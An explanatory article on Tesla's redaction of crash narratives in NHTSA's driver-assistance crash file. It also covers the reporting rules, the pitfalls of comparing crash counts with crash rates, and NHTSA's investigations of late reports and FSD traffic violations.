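# Tesla's withheld driver-assistance crash data, and what withholding shows about safety and about the company's claims

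## Tesla's driver-assistance systems and the records their crashes leave

Tesla, the American electric carmaker, sells software that steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver watches. When one of its cars has a serious crash with that software running, the company must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. NHTSA publishes the reports, but Tesla has the most informative parts blacked out as confidential. Tesla also advertises the software as several times safer than human driving. People have drawn quite different conclusions from these facts, and judging between them requires knowing what the products do and what evidence a crash leaves.

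### Autopilot, Full Self-Driving and Robotaxi

Autopilot is older and simpler than Full Self-Driving (FSD), which Tesla now sells as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which matches the car's speed to the traffic, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in a marked lane. FSD "attempts to drive to your destination", taking the car through intersections, stop signs, roundabouts and turns, according to *About Self-Driving*, a page of Tesla's North American owner's manual. Tesla warns on the same page that none of its features makes the car fully autonomous or replaces the driver.

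Tesla's names for these systems have changed in the past year. The California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, two months after the department found that the company had broken state law by using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) misleadingly. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla had by then already dropped Autopilot as a separate product in the US and Canada. Ro (2026), in *Tesla discontinues the Autopilot feature on its US vehicles*, found only the cruise control left in the company's US online configurator. Buyers who also want the car to steer now subscribe to FSD for $99 a month, though some cars still have Autosteer, depending on model year and configuration.

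In Europe Tesla has done nearly the reverse. Its Irish site still lists Autopilot as standard on new cars. Tesla renamed FSD "Tesla Assisted Driving" after Germany's transport ministry called the old name misleading, according to *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026). Regulators and journalists mostly still use the names Autopilot and FSD.

Robotaxi, Tesla's taxi service, differs from driver assistance because its cars can carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported in August that the cars in Austin, Texas, seemed to be running without supervision. By early November, the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启*, listed seven cities in Texas and Florida where Tesla offered rides with no human monitor in the car. Some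 of the taxis are Cybercabs, which have two doors and no steering wheel or pedals.

### Who is driving

The Society of Automotive Engineers sorts such systems on a scale from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation. For crash data, the important division is between Level 2 and Level 3. On the web page for its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which requires companies to report these crashes, NHTSA defines a Level 2 system as one that controls speed and steering together but requires the human to stay fully engaged in driving at all times. NHTSA calls systems at Level 3 and above automated driving systems. A mature one does the whole driving task without the driver's involvement within its operational design domain, the roads and conditions its makers intend it for. Autopilot and FSD are Level 2 systems, but a taxi with an empty driver's seat cannot be using one, because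 Level 2 requires an engaged driver.

The scale classifies systems by the driver's responsibility rather than by how well the system drives. FSD could drive a car across a city for an hour without the driver touching anything and still be a Level 2 system, because the driver is supposed to be watching the whole time.

This complicates safety statistics, because the crash record of a Level 2 system reflects the software and the driver together. If FSD heads for a barrier and the driver grabs the wheel, there is no crash to record. If FSD drives well for months and the driver stops paying attention, the crash that eventually follows is partly a result of how hard people find it to stay attentive. A good record could therefore owe a lot to either the software or the driver. The record of a driverless taxi comes much closer to measuring the software alone.

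### One crash and its records

On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove into a brick house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) gives two accounts of the crash. The driver told the Harris County Sheriff's Office that he had an automated driving assistance system engaged. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving work, wrote on X that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, that the car reached 73 miles an hour, and that the pedal was still down after the impact. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a driver can override the system with the accelerator while it is engaged. Several records bear on what happened, and different parties hold them.

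One record is in the crashed car. An event data recorder saves a short stretch of data, typically 30 seconds or less, when a crash or near-crash triggers it. *Disclaimers*, a page of Tesla's Model Y manual, lists what the recorder stores: how the car's systems were operating, whether the front occupants had buckled their seat belts, how far the driver was pressing each pedal, and the car's speed. Elluswamy's account depends on the pedal and speed data. Reading the recorder takes special equipment and access to the car or the device. Police can have both, and Tesla can sometimes read the data remotely.

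Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in a car's event data recorder belong to the car's owner or lessee. Before the Act, the Senate Commerce Committee noted in *Senate Report 114-147*, no federal standard covered who owned the data or who could use them. Anyone else now needs the owner's consent unless an exception applies. An article on the legal site Mondaq lists the exceptions: an order from a court or similar authority, an investigation under federal law, medical care after the crash, and traffic-safety research that does not reveal the owner's identity. The ownership rule applies to data the recorder retains and does not mention other data the car has sent to its manufacturer.

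A Tesla can produce two kinds of crash video. The first is the owner's own recordings, made with Dashcam and Sentry Mode, which stay in the car or on an external drive. Tesla promises that it does not receive them, but anyone who has the drive can get the footage if the drive survived the crash. The second is a short clip that the car's cameras can capture when there is a collision or an airbag goes off, and that the car can send to Tesla. Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice* gives the length of these clips as up to 30 seconds for its taxis. Camera recordings that owners agree to share for training the software are normally anonymous, but Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice* excludes collision recordings from that protection, which makes them more useful to crash investigators.

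The fullest record is probably the one on Tesla's servers. The cars log their speed, direction and location, as well as when various systems switch on and off, and periodically send data to the company. Singh's *Tesla Vehicle Data Report* describes a crash log that the car uploads shortly after an impact when it can, using its low-voltage battery if the crash has cut off the main one. Tesla cautions in its *Data Provision Disclosure* that the data may miss part of an event, and that the sampling interval, the length of the recording and the car's connection all limit what the company receives.

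An owner can ask Tesla for a report drawn from this log. Under its disclosure rules, Tesla releases a car's data to others with the owner's consent, at the official request of police or other authorities, under a court order, for research that hides the owner's identity, or when it uses the data in its own defense. The family of the woman in the house would therefore need the driver's cooperation or a court order. Tesla needed neither to post the accelerator reading on X within days of the crash. The reading may well be accurate, but Tesla also holds the rest of the log, and outsiders cannot see what the software was doing in the seconds before the driver pressed the accelerator.

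Police write their own report, based on the scene and what people tell them. State law determines who can get a copy, and the people involved in the crash and their insurers generally can. The report may be wrong about whether FSD was on, because an officer at the roadside has no direct way of knowing and may have to take the word of a driver who, after killing someone, has a reason to blame the software. Tesla has a similar incentive to blame the driver. Many crashes are never reported to the police. In the notes to its safety statistics, Tesla cites an NHTSA estimate of 60% for crashes with only property damage and 32% for crashes with injuries.

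Tesla also writes a crash report for NHTSA. A company must report a crash involving a Level 2 system if the system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of the crash and someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Overriding the system with the accelerator would not by itself exempt the Katy crash. The company must report even if it disputes what it has heard about the crash. NHTSA receives the whole report, including a free-text narrative of what happened. The public version is a spreadsheet row that gives the month but not the day, omits part of the vehicle's identification number, and redacts whatever the company has claimed as confidential.

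NHTSA can investigate crashes itself as well as read what Tesla sends. It opened a special investigation of the Katy crash, one of nearly 50 since 2016 into crashes where it suspected that a Tesla's driver assistance was in use. About two dozen people died in those crashes, The Straits Times reported. Investigators can examine the car, the scene and the recorder, but NHTSA investigates only a small number of crashes this way, and outsiders must rely mostly on the spreadsheet for the rest.

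### Counts and rates

The natural thing to do with a spreadsheet of crashes is to add them up. The total tells one very little about safety until somebody divides it by the amount of driving that produced it. Take two invented fleets, each using its own maker's driver-assistance software:

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Highway miles | 400 million | 40 million |
| Highway crashes | 40 | 2 |
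| City miles | 100 million | 40 million |
| City crashes | 60 | 18 |
| **All crashes** | **100** | **20** |
| Crashes per 100 million miles, all roads | 20 | 25 |
| Crashes per 100 million miles, highway | 10 | 5 |
| Crashes per 100 million miles, city | 60 | 45 |

Fleet A has five times as many crashes as Fleet B but fewer per mile, with 20 crashes per 100 million miles against Fleet B's 25. When the miles are split by road type, Fleet B has the lower crash rate both on highways and in the city. Fleet A has the lower overall rate only because it did four-fifths of its driving on highways, where both fleets crash less often. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and it can occur without any manipulation of the data when two fleets drive in different places.

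NHTSA's crash counts lack exposure data, meaning miles driven by road type and conditions. Companies do not have to give the agency their mileage, and it cautions that its counts are not adjusted for it. The counts also depend on how manufacturers learn of crashes. A manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically, as Tesla's do, learns of crashes that a rival would hear about only if a customer contacted it, so it can file more reports even if its cars are no worse.

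Even a published mileage may not be the right one for calculating a crash rate. On September 3, 2026, Tesla announced that its taxis had driven more than one million miles without supervision, up from 380,000 in late July (James 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). On December 2 it announced ten million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not tell whether the new figure included miles with a human supervisor or testing before the paid service began. Some of the increase is presumably growth, but if much of it comes from counting supervised miles, dividing the unsupervised cars' crashes by ten million will give a rate that is much too low.

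### The dispute

Tesla calls the safety benefit of FSD "clear and undeniable", and its sales pages say the system is seven times safer than human drivers, measured against Tesla's own estimate of the US average. Critics answer that Tesla holds most of the data that could confirm or refute this, and that outsiders cannot see it. Some conclude only that the claim is unproven. In the TechCrunch article *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*, Tekedra Mawakana, co-chief executive of the rival taxi company Waymo, argues similarly that a company that is not transparent has not done what it must to earn the right to make the roads safer. Other critics say the system is dangerous. They can point to NHTSA's investigation of 3.2 million Teslas over whether FSD copes with glare, fog and other poor visibility, or to a calculation by Electrek, repeated by The Next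 Web (2026), that Tesla's taxis in Austin crash about four times as often as human drivers. But an open investigation is not yet a finding, and a crash rate for taxis does not carry over directly to a system with a driver supervising it. Gaps in the published data can leave Tesla's claim unproven even if FSD is as safe as advertised, but showing that it is dangerous takes evidence about how the cars actually drive.

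## What Tesla withholds, and how other manufacturers report

Critics who say that Tesla hides its crash data may mean any of five things. A carmaker can fail to record what happened in a crash, fail to report the crash to NHTSA, report it late, report it in full but have the public copy redacted, or publish only the totals it chooses. If a car recorded nothing, nobody may ever know what the software did. If Tesla has a report redacted, NHTSA's investigators can still read the full version, but the public cannot. All five are relevant to Tesla, but most of what it withholds is information redacted from reports that NHTSA already holds.

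### Five kinds of withholding

Tesla records more about crashes than many of its rivals. NHTSA cautions that many Level 2 systems can store little about whether the automation was on. The clearest gap in Tesla's reports is in injury data. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hit record 207 in a single month*, an analysis of NHTSA's file from July 2026, found that the vast majority of Tesla's crashes were listed with a severity of "Unknown". A car can transmit that an airbag went off, but not whether anyone was hurt. NHTSA requires a company to update its report if it receives new information, but does not require it to look for any, so Tesla may never find out.

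Outsiders have a harder time telling whether Tesla leaves some crashes out of its reports altogether, because they would have to notice a missing row. In a letter to NHTSA released in June by Senator Markey's office (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal described one way this could happen. If a crash wrecks a car's communications equipment, Tesla's automated system receives nothing, and the senators wrote that this had reportedly happened in several fatal crashes. Tesla must still report such a crash if it learns of it another way, such as from an injured person's claim.

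Electrek, an electric-car news site, once thought NHTSA's file was missing a fatal crash in Vineland, New Jersey, that had been in the news. The crash appeared in the file's next release, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, a running investigation begun in September 2026 and updated in October.

Some delay is normal. Companies have five days to report the most severe crashes and report the others monthly, and NHTSA then updates the public file once a month. Electrek's count for May 2026 rose from 68 to 207 with a single new release, presumably in large part because the previous release had stopped at May 15. Electrek warned that 207 was a minimum, but Lambert (2026) still gave 207 for May in *Tesla's record month*, after going through the file again in September.

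A revised report does not necessarily indicate concealment either. Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla had changed its account of a July 2025 taxi crash from property damage only to a hospitalization. According to the narrative Tesla has since released, the safety monitor in the car reported pain only later. NHTSA's rules require an update in such a case. However, NHTSA is concerned about late reports from Tesla and is investigating how the company reports crashes.

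Tesla also publishes summary figures of its own choosing, mainly how many miles cars using FSD travel per collision, without data on the individual crashes. Electrek accuses it of being selective about individual cases too. Within days of the crash in Katy, Texas, Tesla announced that the driver had floored the accelerator, but it withholds the details of nearly all other crashes. Tesla had a reason to comment on Katy, because the driver had told the sheriff's office that the system was engaged. Still, a company that releases details only when they favor it can mislead the public even if everything it publishes is true.

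### What the public can see of a crash report

In NHTSA's public spreadsheet, the main fields for a Tesla that was using Autopilot or FSD normally look like this:

| Field | In the public file |
|---|---|
| Place | City and state |
| Date and time | Month, year and time of day, but not the day |
| Vehicle | Make, model, model year and part of the identification number |
| Circumstances | Type of road, and the car's speed and movement before the crash |
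| Automation | Whether it was engaged, and whether Tesla verified this |
| Injuries | Severity, mostly "Unknown" |
| Software version | Blacked out |
| Whether the car was within its operational design domain | Blacked out |
| Narrative | Blacked out |

Some of the gaps come from NHTSA, which leaves out the day of each crash and, to protect people's privacy, shortens the vehicle identification number. A company may claim confidentiality for only three of the fields that NHTSA would otherwise publish, and Tesla claims all three on nearly every Level 2 report.

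Each of those fields then carries the stamp "REDACTED, MAY CONTAIN CONFIDENTIAL BUSINESS INFORMATION". NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, a guide to the fields as they stood before a 2025 amendment, explains that the stamp means the company has claimed confidentiality, not that NHTSA has ruled on the claim. NHTSA keeps the field hidden until its chief counsel decides.

Companies used to redact more crash details. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser who directs a research center on autonomy at George Mason University, complained to a House subcommittee in 2023 that details of where crashes happened were also heavily redacted. Noah Washington, an automotive journalist, quotes her testimony in Torque News. Tesla's rows now show the city and state, so the senators exaggerated when they asked NHTSA why it lets Tesla redact "all details" of its crashes. Electrek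 has matched some rows to crashes reported in the local news.

One of the rows Lambert matched is for a crash that killed three people in Upper Marlboro, Maryland, in July 2026. The visible fields show a Tesla turning left at 20 mph with its driver assistance "Verified Engaged", which means Tesla confirmed from the car's data that the system was on. A left turn suggests FSD, since Autopilot only keeps a car in its lane, but the driver could also have been steering. Tesla knows which system the car was using, and so does NHTSA if Tesla filled in the form properly.

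Because Tesla blacks out the software version, nobody outside the company can reliably separate Autopilot crashes from FSD crashes in the federal crash file. Journalists have to name both, as in The Driven's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026). Tesla makes its boldest safety claims about FSD, and researchers cannot use the file to check them even roughly if an unknown share of the crashes involved Autopilot, an older product. They also cannot see whether crashes rose or fell after Tesla released a new version.

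Blame for a crash depends partly on whether the car was within its operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. If the system failed within those conditions, the software may be at fault. If the car was outside them, the driver may have misused the system, but there is also the question of why Tesla let the driver switch it on.

The narrative is the most important of the three fields, partly because people misread the others without it. NHTSA counts a system as engaged if it was on at any point in the 30-second reporting window, but "Verified Engaged" sounds as though the software was driving at the moment of impact, and Washington took it that way. The blogger Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, found five crashes of Tesla taxis that Tesla had filed as "verified engaged" although a human operator was driving the car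 remotely. In two of them, Tesla also did not mark a remote operator in the driver field, and the operator's presence was disclosed only in the narrative.

Another example is the taxi crash that Fortune described as a right-turn crash "into an SUV" when the narrative was still secret. In the narrative, the SUV hits the taxi from behind.

A narrative is still the company's account of a crash in which it has an interest. In one taxi report from June 2026, Tesla wrote that its car had stopped before an SUV reversed into it, but elsewhere on the same form it listed the car's movement as "Backing". Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* found the contradiction by comparing the two fields. Nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can make that comparison for a Level 2 report while the narrative is blacked out.

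### How many crashes Tesla reports

In July 2026, Electrek counted 3,763 Tesla crashes involving Level 2 systems, and it counted nearly 4,000 in the later investigation. For the July figure, it combined NHTSA's latest file with the archive, whose earliest crashes date from 2019, and kept only the newest version of each report. In both counts, Tesla accounted for about 85% of the industry's reports and had redacted the narrative in 99.9% of its own. That leaves about four crashes in the July count with a narrative the public can read. Electrek wants Tesla to stop the redactions and NHTSA to stop accepting them, so it is not neutral, but its figures come from a file that anyone can download.

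Monthly crash counts have been rising fast. The 207 crashes in May 2026 were a record when Electrek published its July analysis, and more than Tesla had reported for all of 2021. Lambert later found 209 for June and 236 for July. Electrek counted 180, 261, 269, 476 and 826 crashes in the first halves of 2022 through 2026, respectively. NHTSA changed the criteria for reportable crashes on June 16, 2025, so the 2026 figure and the last two weeks of the 2025 figure may not be fully comparable with the earlier ones.

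Counts of crashes in which an airbag deployed are somewhat more reliable, because Tesla's cars can detect deployment automatically. Motorhead counted 950 such crashes from January to September 2026, including 414 off the highway, and found that both highway and non-highway crashes had more than doubled in a year. NHTSA's current file begins in mid-June 2025, so a comparison that leaves out the archive undercounts 2025 crashes and exaggerates the increase.

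None of this shows that the cars have become more dangerous per mile. Tesla has sold more cars and FSD subscriptions, and Electrek acknowledges that the crash rate could be falling while the count rises. Lambert, who runs Electrek, has tested a recent version of FSD and considers it the most capable Level 2 system a consumer can buy.

Tesla's 85% share of the industry's reports has the same problem, because nobody outside the companies knows its share of the miles driven with driver assistance. Electrek believes that Tesla's customers drive more of these miles than any other company's. The crash file is consistent with very different crash rates, depending on that share. If Tesla accounts for half of all Level 2 miles, its rate of reported crashes is 5.7 times that of all the other companies combined. If its share is 85%, the rates are equal, and if it is 95%, Tesla's rate is less than a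 third of the others'.

Tesla's cars send it crash data automatically, which skews the comparison further. If the other companies learned of only one in three of their crashes, Tesla's true share would be about 65% instead of 85%. When NHTSA first released the data, in 2022, it warned that they "cannot be used to compare the safety of manufacturers against one another". That warning still holds for both Tesla's critics and its defenders.

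### Other makers of driver assistance

Redaction rates are much easier to compare than crash rates because they do not depend on mileage. In the file that Electrek analyzed in July, General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota had redacted essentially none of their narratives. Electrek calls Tesla the only high-volume reporter that redacts everything. The senators wrote in their letter that no other company regularly redacts such details. They took this claim from Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, so it is not a separate count of the redactions in the file.

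The other carmakers have much less to disclose. If Tesla's 3,763 crashes were 85% of the total, all the other companies together had reported roughly 660. In NHTSA's first release Honda had reported 90 crashes, Ford five, Toyota four and General Motors two. A company with a handful of reports risks less by leaving them open than one with thousands, and one could argue that the comparison flatters Tesla's rivals for this reason. I doubt that—

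given that Waymo leaves its narratives open although it reports far more driverless crashes than Tesla does—the number of reports explains much.

Many of the crash narratives that the public can read for Level 2 cars probably contain little information. Carmakers whose vehicles transmit little data may know only what a customer told them, and the customer may not have known whether the system was on. Tesla often has data from the car itself, and sometimes video, so it could write some of the most informative narratives.

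NHTSA can compare the full narratives across companies, so Washington goes too far when he argues that Tesla's redactions compromise the agency's ability to find defects. The redactions harm people outside the agency, such as independent researchers, insurers trying to price the risk, and owners deciding how far to trust the car.

### Driverless taxis

Until May 2026 Tesla treated its taxis the same way. Companies that run driverless cars report under a broader rule, which also covers crashes that only cause property damage above a certain threshold or end with a vehicle being towed. Tesla may therefore have to report a taxi that scrapes a pole but not a customer's car that does the same on FSD, so the two sets of counts aren't directly comparable.

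When Washington compared the companies, Waymo had filed 697 reports with full narratives, while Tesla's narratives were all still redacted. Waymo's narratives often ran to more than 200 words and described each vehicle's maneuvers, the weather and whether passengers were wearing seat belts. Three smaller operators, Zoox, Avride and May Mobility, also published detailed accounts. Waymo filed more reports because its fleet is much larger.

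Tesla then refiled its old taxi reports without the confidentiality claim. The narratives of all 17 crashes, which happened between July 2025 and March 2026, became public in NHTSA's May release, as Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reported on May 15. TechCrunch confirmed the change the same day in *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators*, which quotes the narratives Tesla submitted to NHTSA. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* also described the data as newly unredacted, but it relied on TechCrunch. In most of the newly disclosed crashes, another vehicle ran into Tesla's.

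Tesla has kept to the new practice since, and by July it had filed four more taxi reports with readable narratives. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from September, in which a taxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph and a passenger later reported seeking medical care.

Tesla changed nothing for customers' cars. Lambert found the same three fields blacked out in Tesla's reports of all four fatal crashes for July 2026, two months after it had opened the taxi narratives. Tesla had told regulators that it would "suffer financial harm" if its crash data became public, because competitors could use it to judge Tesla's progress. It is not obvious why this should apply to a customer's Model Y but not to a taxi, since the taxis run a modified version of FSD and compete directly with Waymo. One possible difference is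 that a crash in a customer's car involves a private driver, who may dispute fault with Tesla.

When crash narratives are public, outsiders can use them to investigate questions that nobody thought of when the reports were filed. After the taxi narratives revealed Tesla's remote drivers, Motorhead searched more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox and found none that described a person driving the car remotely when it crashed. Nobody outside NHTSA and Tesla could search Tesla's Level 2 narratives in the same way, for instance to count how often drivers took over just before impact. By November, Motorhead had counted 43 crashes involving Tesla's taxis. Even if the public can read all 43 narratives, they cover only about 1% of the crashes that Tesla has reported.

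## What NHTSA can require, and what it does not collect

NHTSA can read the narratives that Tesla blacks out. It can also demand logs and video from the cars, the results of Tesla's internal tests, and the number of miles customers have driven with FSD on. But it makes most of these demands only after opening an investigation. The crash reports it routinely collects contain much less information, and no mileage.

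### Demands, penalties and recalls

American carmakers can sell a new model without a regulator's approval. They certify that it meets the federal safety standards, and NHTSA checks later, if at all. Much of the agency's work is therefore looking for defects in cars that people already drive, and it depends on the manufacturers for a lot of the evidence.

A section of the federal vehicle safety law, 49 U.S.C. 30166, lets NHTSA order anyone to file reports or answer specific questions. A general order goes to many companies, and a special order goes to one. NHTSA's investigators also rely on this section when they send a company an information request, which is a detailed letter of questions.

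On September 3, 2026, the day Tesla began commercial service with the Cybercab, NHTSA opened an audit of how the company had certified the car. NHTSA's *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026) gave Tesla until September 30 to answer and required a responsible officer to swear that the company had searched its records diligently and answered completely. Anyone who falsifies or withholds information in response risks up to 15 years in prison.

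The usual penalty for a late or incomplete answer is a fine. Section 30165 allows fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. A single violation would take nearly 14 years to reach that maximum, so the fines matter to a large company mainly when it has committed many violations at once. NHTSA can also ask the Justice Department to sue for the answers.

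Manufacturers must give NHTSA some information without being asked. When they find a safety defect, they must tell the agency and recall the cars. Separate early-warning rules require them to regularly submit figures on deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims. NHTSA looks for signs of defects in these figures, drivers' complaints, crash reports and the news.

When NHTSA sees a possible defect, it usually opens a preliminary evaluation to find out how common and serious the problem is. It can then close the case or upgrade it to an engineering analysis, which involves deeper technical testing, further information requests and comparisons with other manufacturers. According to Electrek, an engineering analysis normally takes up to 18 months and has historically been the last step before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall.

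The process can be slow. NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation of how FSD performs in reduced visibility on October 17, 2024, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026, about 17 months later. If that analysis takes the usual 18 months, NHTSA will have taken almost three years to decide whether to seek a recall, and by then many owners will be driving with different software.

Tesla can also change the software while NHTSA is still investigating it. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported one such case in April. Tesla had issued six updates to the remote driving feature, and NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation because incidents were few and minor. Electrek noted NHTSA's caveat that the closure "does not constitute a finding that a safety-related defect does not exist". Tesla therefore cannot cite a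 closed investigation as proof that a feature is safe.

### The Standing General Order

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report serious crashes involving automation as they occur, so the agency does not have to open an investigation to learn of them. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025.

The order binds only the companies NHTSA named in it and served with a copy. In May 2026 these numbered 106, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), a notice about renewing the order. They include large carmakers such as Ford and Honda, operators of driverless cars, and suppliers such as Nvidia. Individual drivers do not have to report anything.

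NHTSA wrote the definitions broadly to leave companies few judgment calls. A crash is any physical impact with another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car can be involved in a crash without touching anything. If a Tesla on FSD brakes hard for no reason and the two cars behind it collide, Tesla may have to report the crash because its car allegedly contributed to it.

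The software counts as engaged if it was on within the 30-second window, or if the driver tried to switch it on then and it did not turn on. NHTSA keeps the window this long to allow for the time a driver needs to take back control and for confusion about whether the car or the person is driving.

A company's duty to report a crash begins when it has "notice" of the crash, which means information from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if the company has not verified it.

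What a company must report, and how soon, depends on the type of automation:

| Outcome of the crash | Level 2, such as Autopilot or FSD | Automated driving system, as in a driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | No report | Within five days |
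| Only property damage, above $1,000 | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
| Only property damage, up to $1,000, where the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
| Only property damage, up to $1,000, where another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |

The airbag deployment or tow that triggers a report can involve any vehicle in the crash. If a Tesla on Autopilot hits an older car and only the other car's airbag goes off, Tesla must report the crash, but only if someone tells Tesla that the airbag went off.

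In June 2025, NHTSA dropped towing as a trigger for reporting crashes that involve Level 2 systems, though some press accounts still list it. The agency kept the trigger for driverless cars. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) singled out dropping the trigger for Level 2 systems as the most notable change. NHTSA may now never learn of a crash that leaves a car too damaged to drive if no airbag went off and nobody went to hospital.

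Tesla's monthly counts have risen steeply since the 2025 amendment. The amendment removed one trigger for Level 2 reports and added none, so it cannot explain the rise.

NHTSA made other changes to reduce paperwork. Companies used to have one day to report the most serious crashes and, after a change described in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023), five days to report less serious ones. In 2025, NHTSA gave them five days for both. It also stopped requiring monthly filings from companies with no crashes to report, and let one company report a crash for all those involved unless another had different information. NHTSA estimates that the whole industry will spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,319.

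Consumer Reports' main complaint was that none of this dealt with companies that fail to report crashes, and it said many had "drastically underreported" them. Under earlier versions of the order, some companies also mislabelled Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, or the reverse, in their crash reports. NHTSA has been working with them to correct the records.

The order also expires three years after its issue in April 2025, and NHTSA separately needs approval from the White House budget office to collect the information. The last approval, from March 2023, was for three years. In March 2026 NHTSA announced that it would seek an extension (docket NHTSA-2026-0529). In its second notice, on May 26 (91 Fed. Reg. 30,790), it asked for a "reinstatement" instead, which suggests that the old approval had run out in between. Companies do not have to answer a federal information request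 that lacks a valid approval number, so a long lapse could have weakened the order. Tesla kept reporting, and its July crashes are in the public file.

NHTSA received 14 comments on the renewal and left the order as it was. One commenter wanted the agency to stop collecting reports on Level 2 systems. NHTSA refused, saying that those reports had informed numerous investigations.

### The late crash reports

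In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit, AQ25002, of whether Tesla was following the order. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) lists more than 120 Tesla reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. Tesla should have reported most of these crashes within one or five days of receiving notice of them. It filed many of the reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. Tesla told NHTSA that a problem with its data collection had caused the delays and that it had since fixed the problem.

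Whether a report was legally late depends on when Tesla had notice of the crash. If a driver first complained six months after a crash and Tesla reported it that week, Tesla would have complied. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for the date of notice for every report on the list. It also asked about the reports that Tesla attributed to "Internal Data Process Review", including when a Tesla employee first learned of each crash.

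Under the order, notice includes electronic information that a company has received from any internal or external source, so Tesla would have difficulty arguing that it had no notice of a crash until someone read the data on its servers. If NHTSA treated 120 late reports as separate violations in one series, the daily fines would reach the legal maximum in about six weeks.

NHTSA also suspected that some crashes were missing from Tesla's reports altogether. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, sent on September 25, 2025, NHTSA cited allegations that customers had reported crashes on Autopilot or FSD to Tesla through consumer claims, and that Tesla might not have reported these crashes to the agency. NHTSA demanded a list of every reportable crash since August 2021 that Tesla had learned of through such claims and not reported.

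Two weeks later NHTSA replaced the letter and dropped the demand for a list. It asked instead how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits whose allegations Tesla's own data do not support. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which Tesla had reportedly blamed on a drunk driver, and asked Tesla to name any data source for which its reporting might still be incomplete. These questions are reasonable, but Tesla could answer most of them by describing its procedures. The original demand would have made Tesla search its claims files, which seems a better way to find missing crashes.

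Tesla's answers were due on November 21, 2025. The inquiry was still open in March 2026, according to Electrek, and NHTSA does not appear to have published a finding since.

The evidence so far fits Tesla's explanation fairly well. A company that wanted to hide these crashes would have had little reason to report them later in a batch, with dates that showed the delay. In its letters, NHTSA also mentions problems with communication modules in some cars, which could have kept data from reaching Tesla. But NHTSA discovered the delays by reviewing reports that Tesla eventually filed. If Tesla never reports a crash, NHTSA has to learn of it from police reports, news stories or drivers' complaints, so the reports the audit started with could not show how many crashes are missing.

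### The traffic violations

NHTSA opened the other case, investigation PE25012, on October 7, 2025, to find out how often FSD breaks traffic laws and how dangerous this is. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers about 2.9 million Teslas and 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people and killed nobody.

Of the 58 incidents, 44 came from complaints people sent to NHTSA. The other 14 came from news stories and crash reports under the Standing General Order, and none came from the early-warning reports.

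Many of the complaints were about red lights. In six reported crashes, a Tesla with FSD on entered an intersection against a red light and collided with other vehicles. People were hurt in four of those crashes. At least some of the cars seem to have stopped first, then set off while the light was still red. Several incidents occurred at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the fault might be repeatable. Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there. In other incidents, FSD crossed into oncoming lanes or drove straight from a turn-only lane.

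The driver of a Level 2 car remains responsible for obeying the law, so a traffic violation on FSD is not automatically a defect in FSD. NHTSA's investigators are asking whether FSD commits violations so unexpectedly that even an attentive driver has no time to step in. A driver who sees the car approaching a red light too fast can brake, but has much less chance to intervene if the car has been standing at the light and then moves off into cross traffic.

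By December NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent on December 3, shows how much it can demand once an investigation is open. It told Tesla to give, month by month:

- the number of cars equipped with FSD
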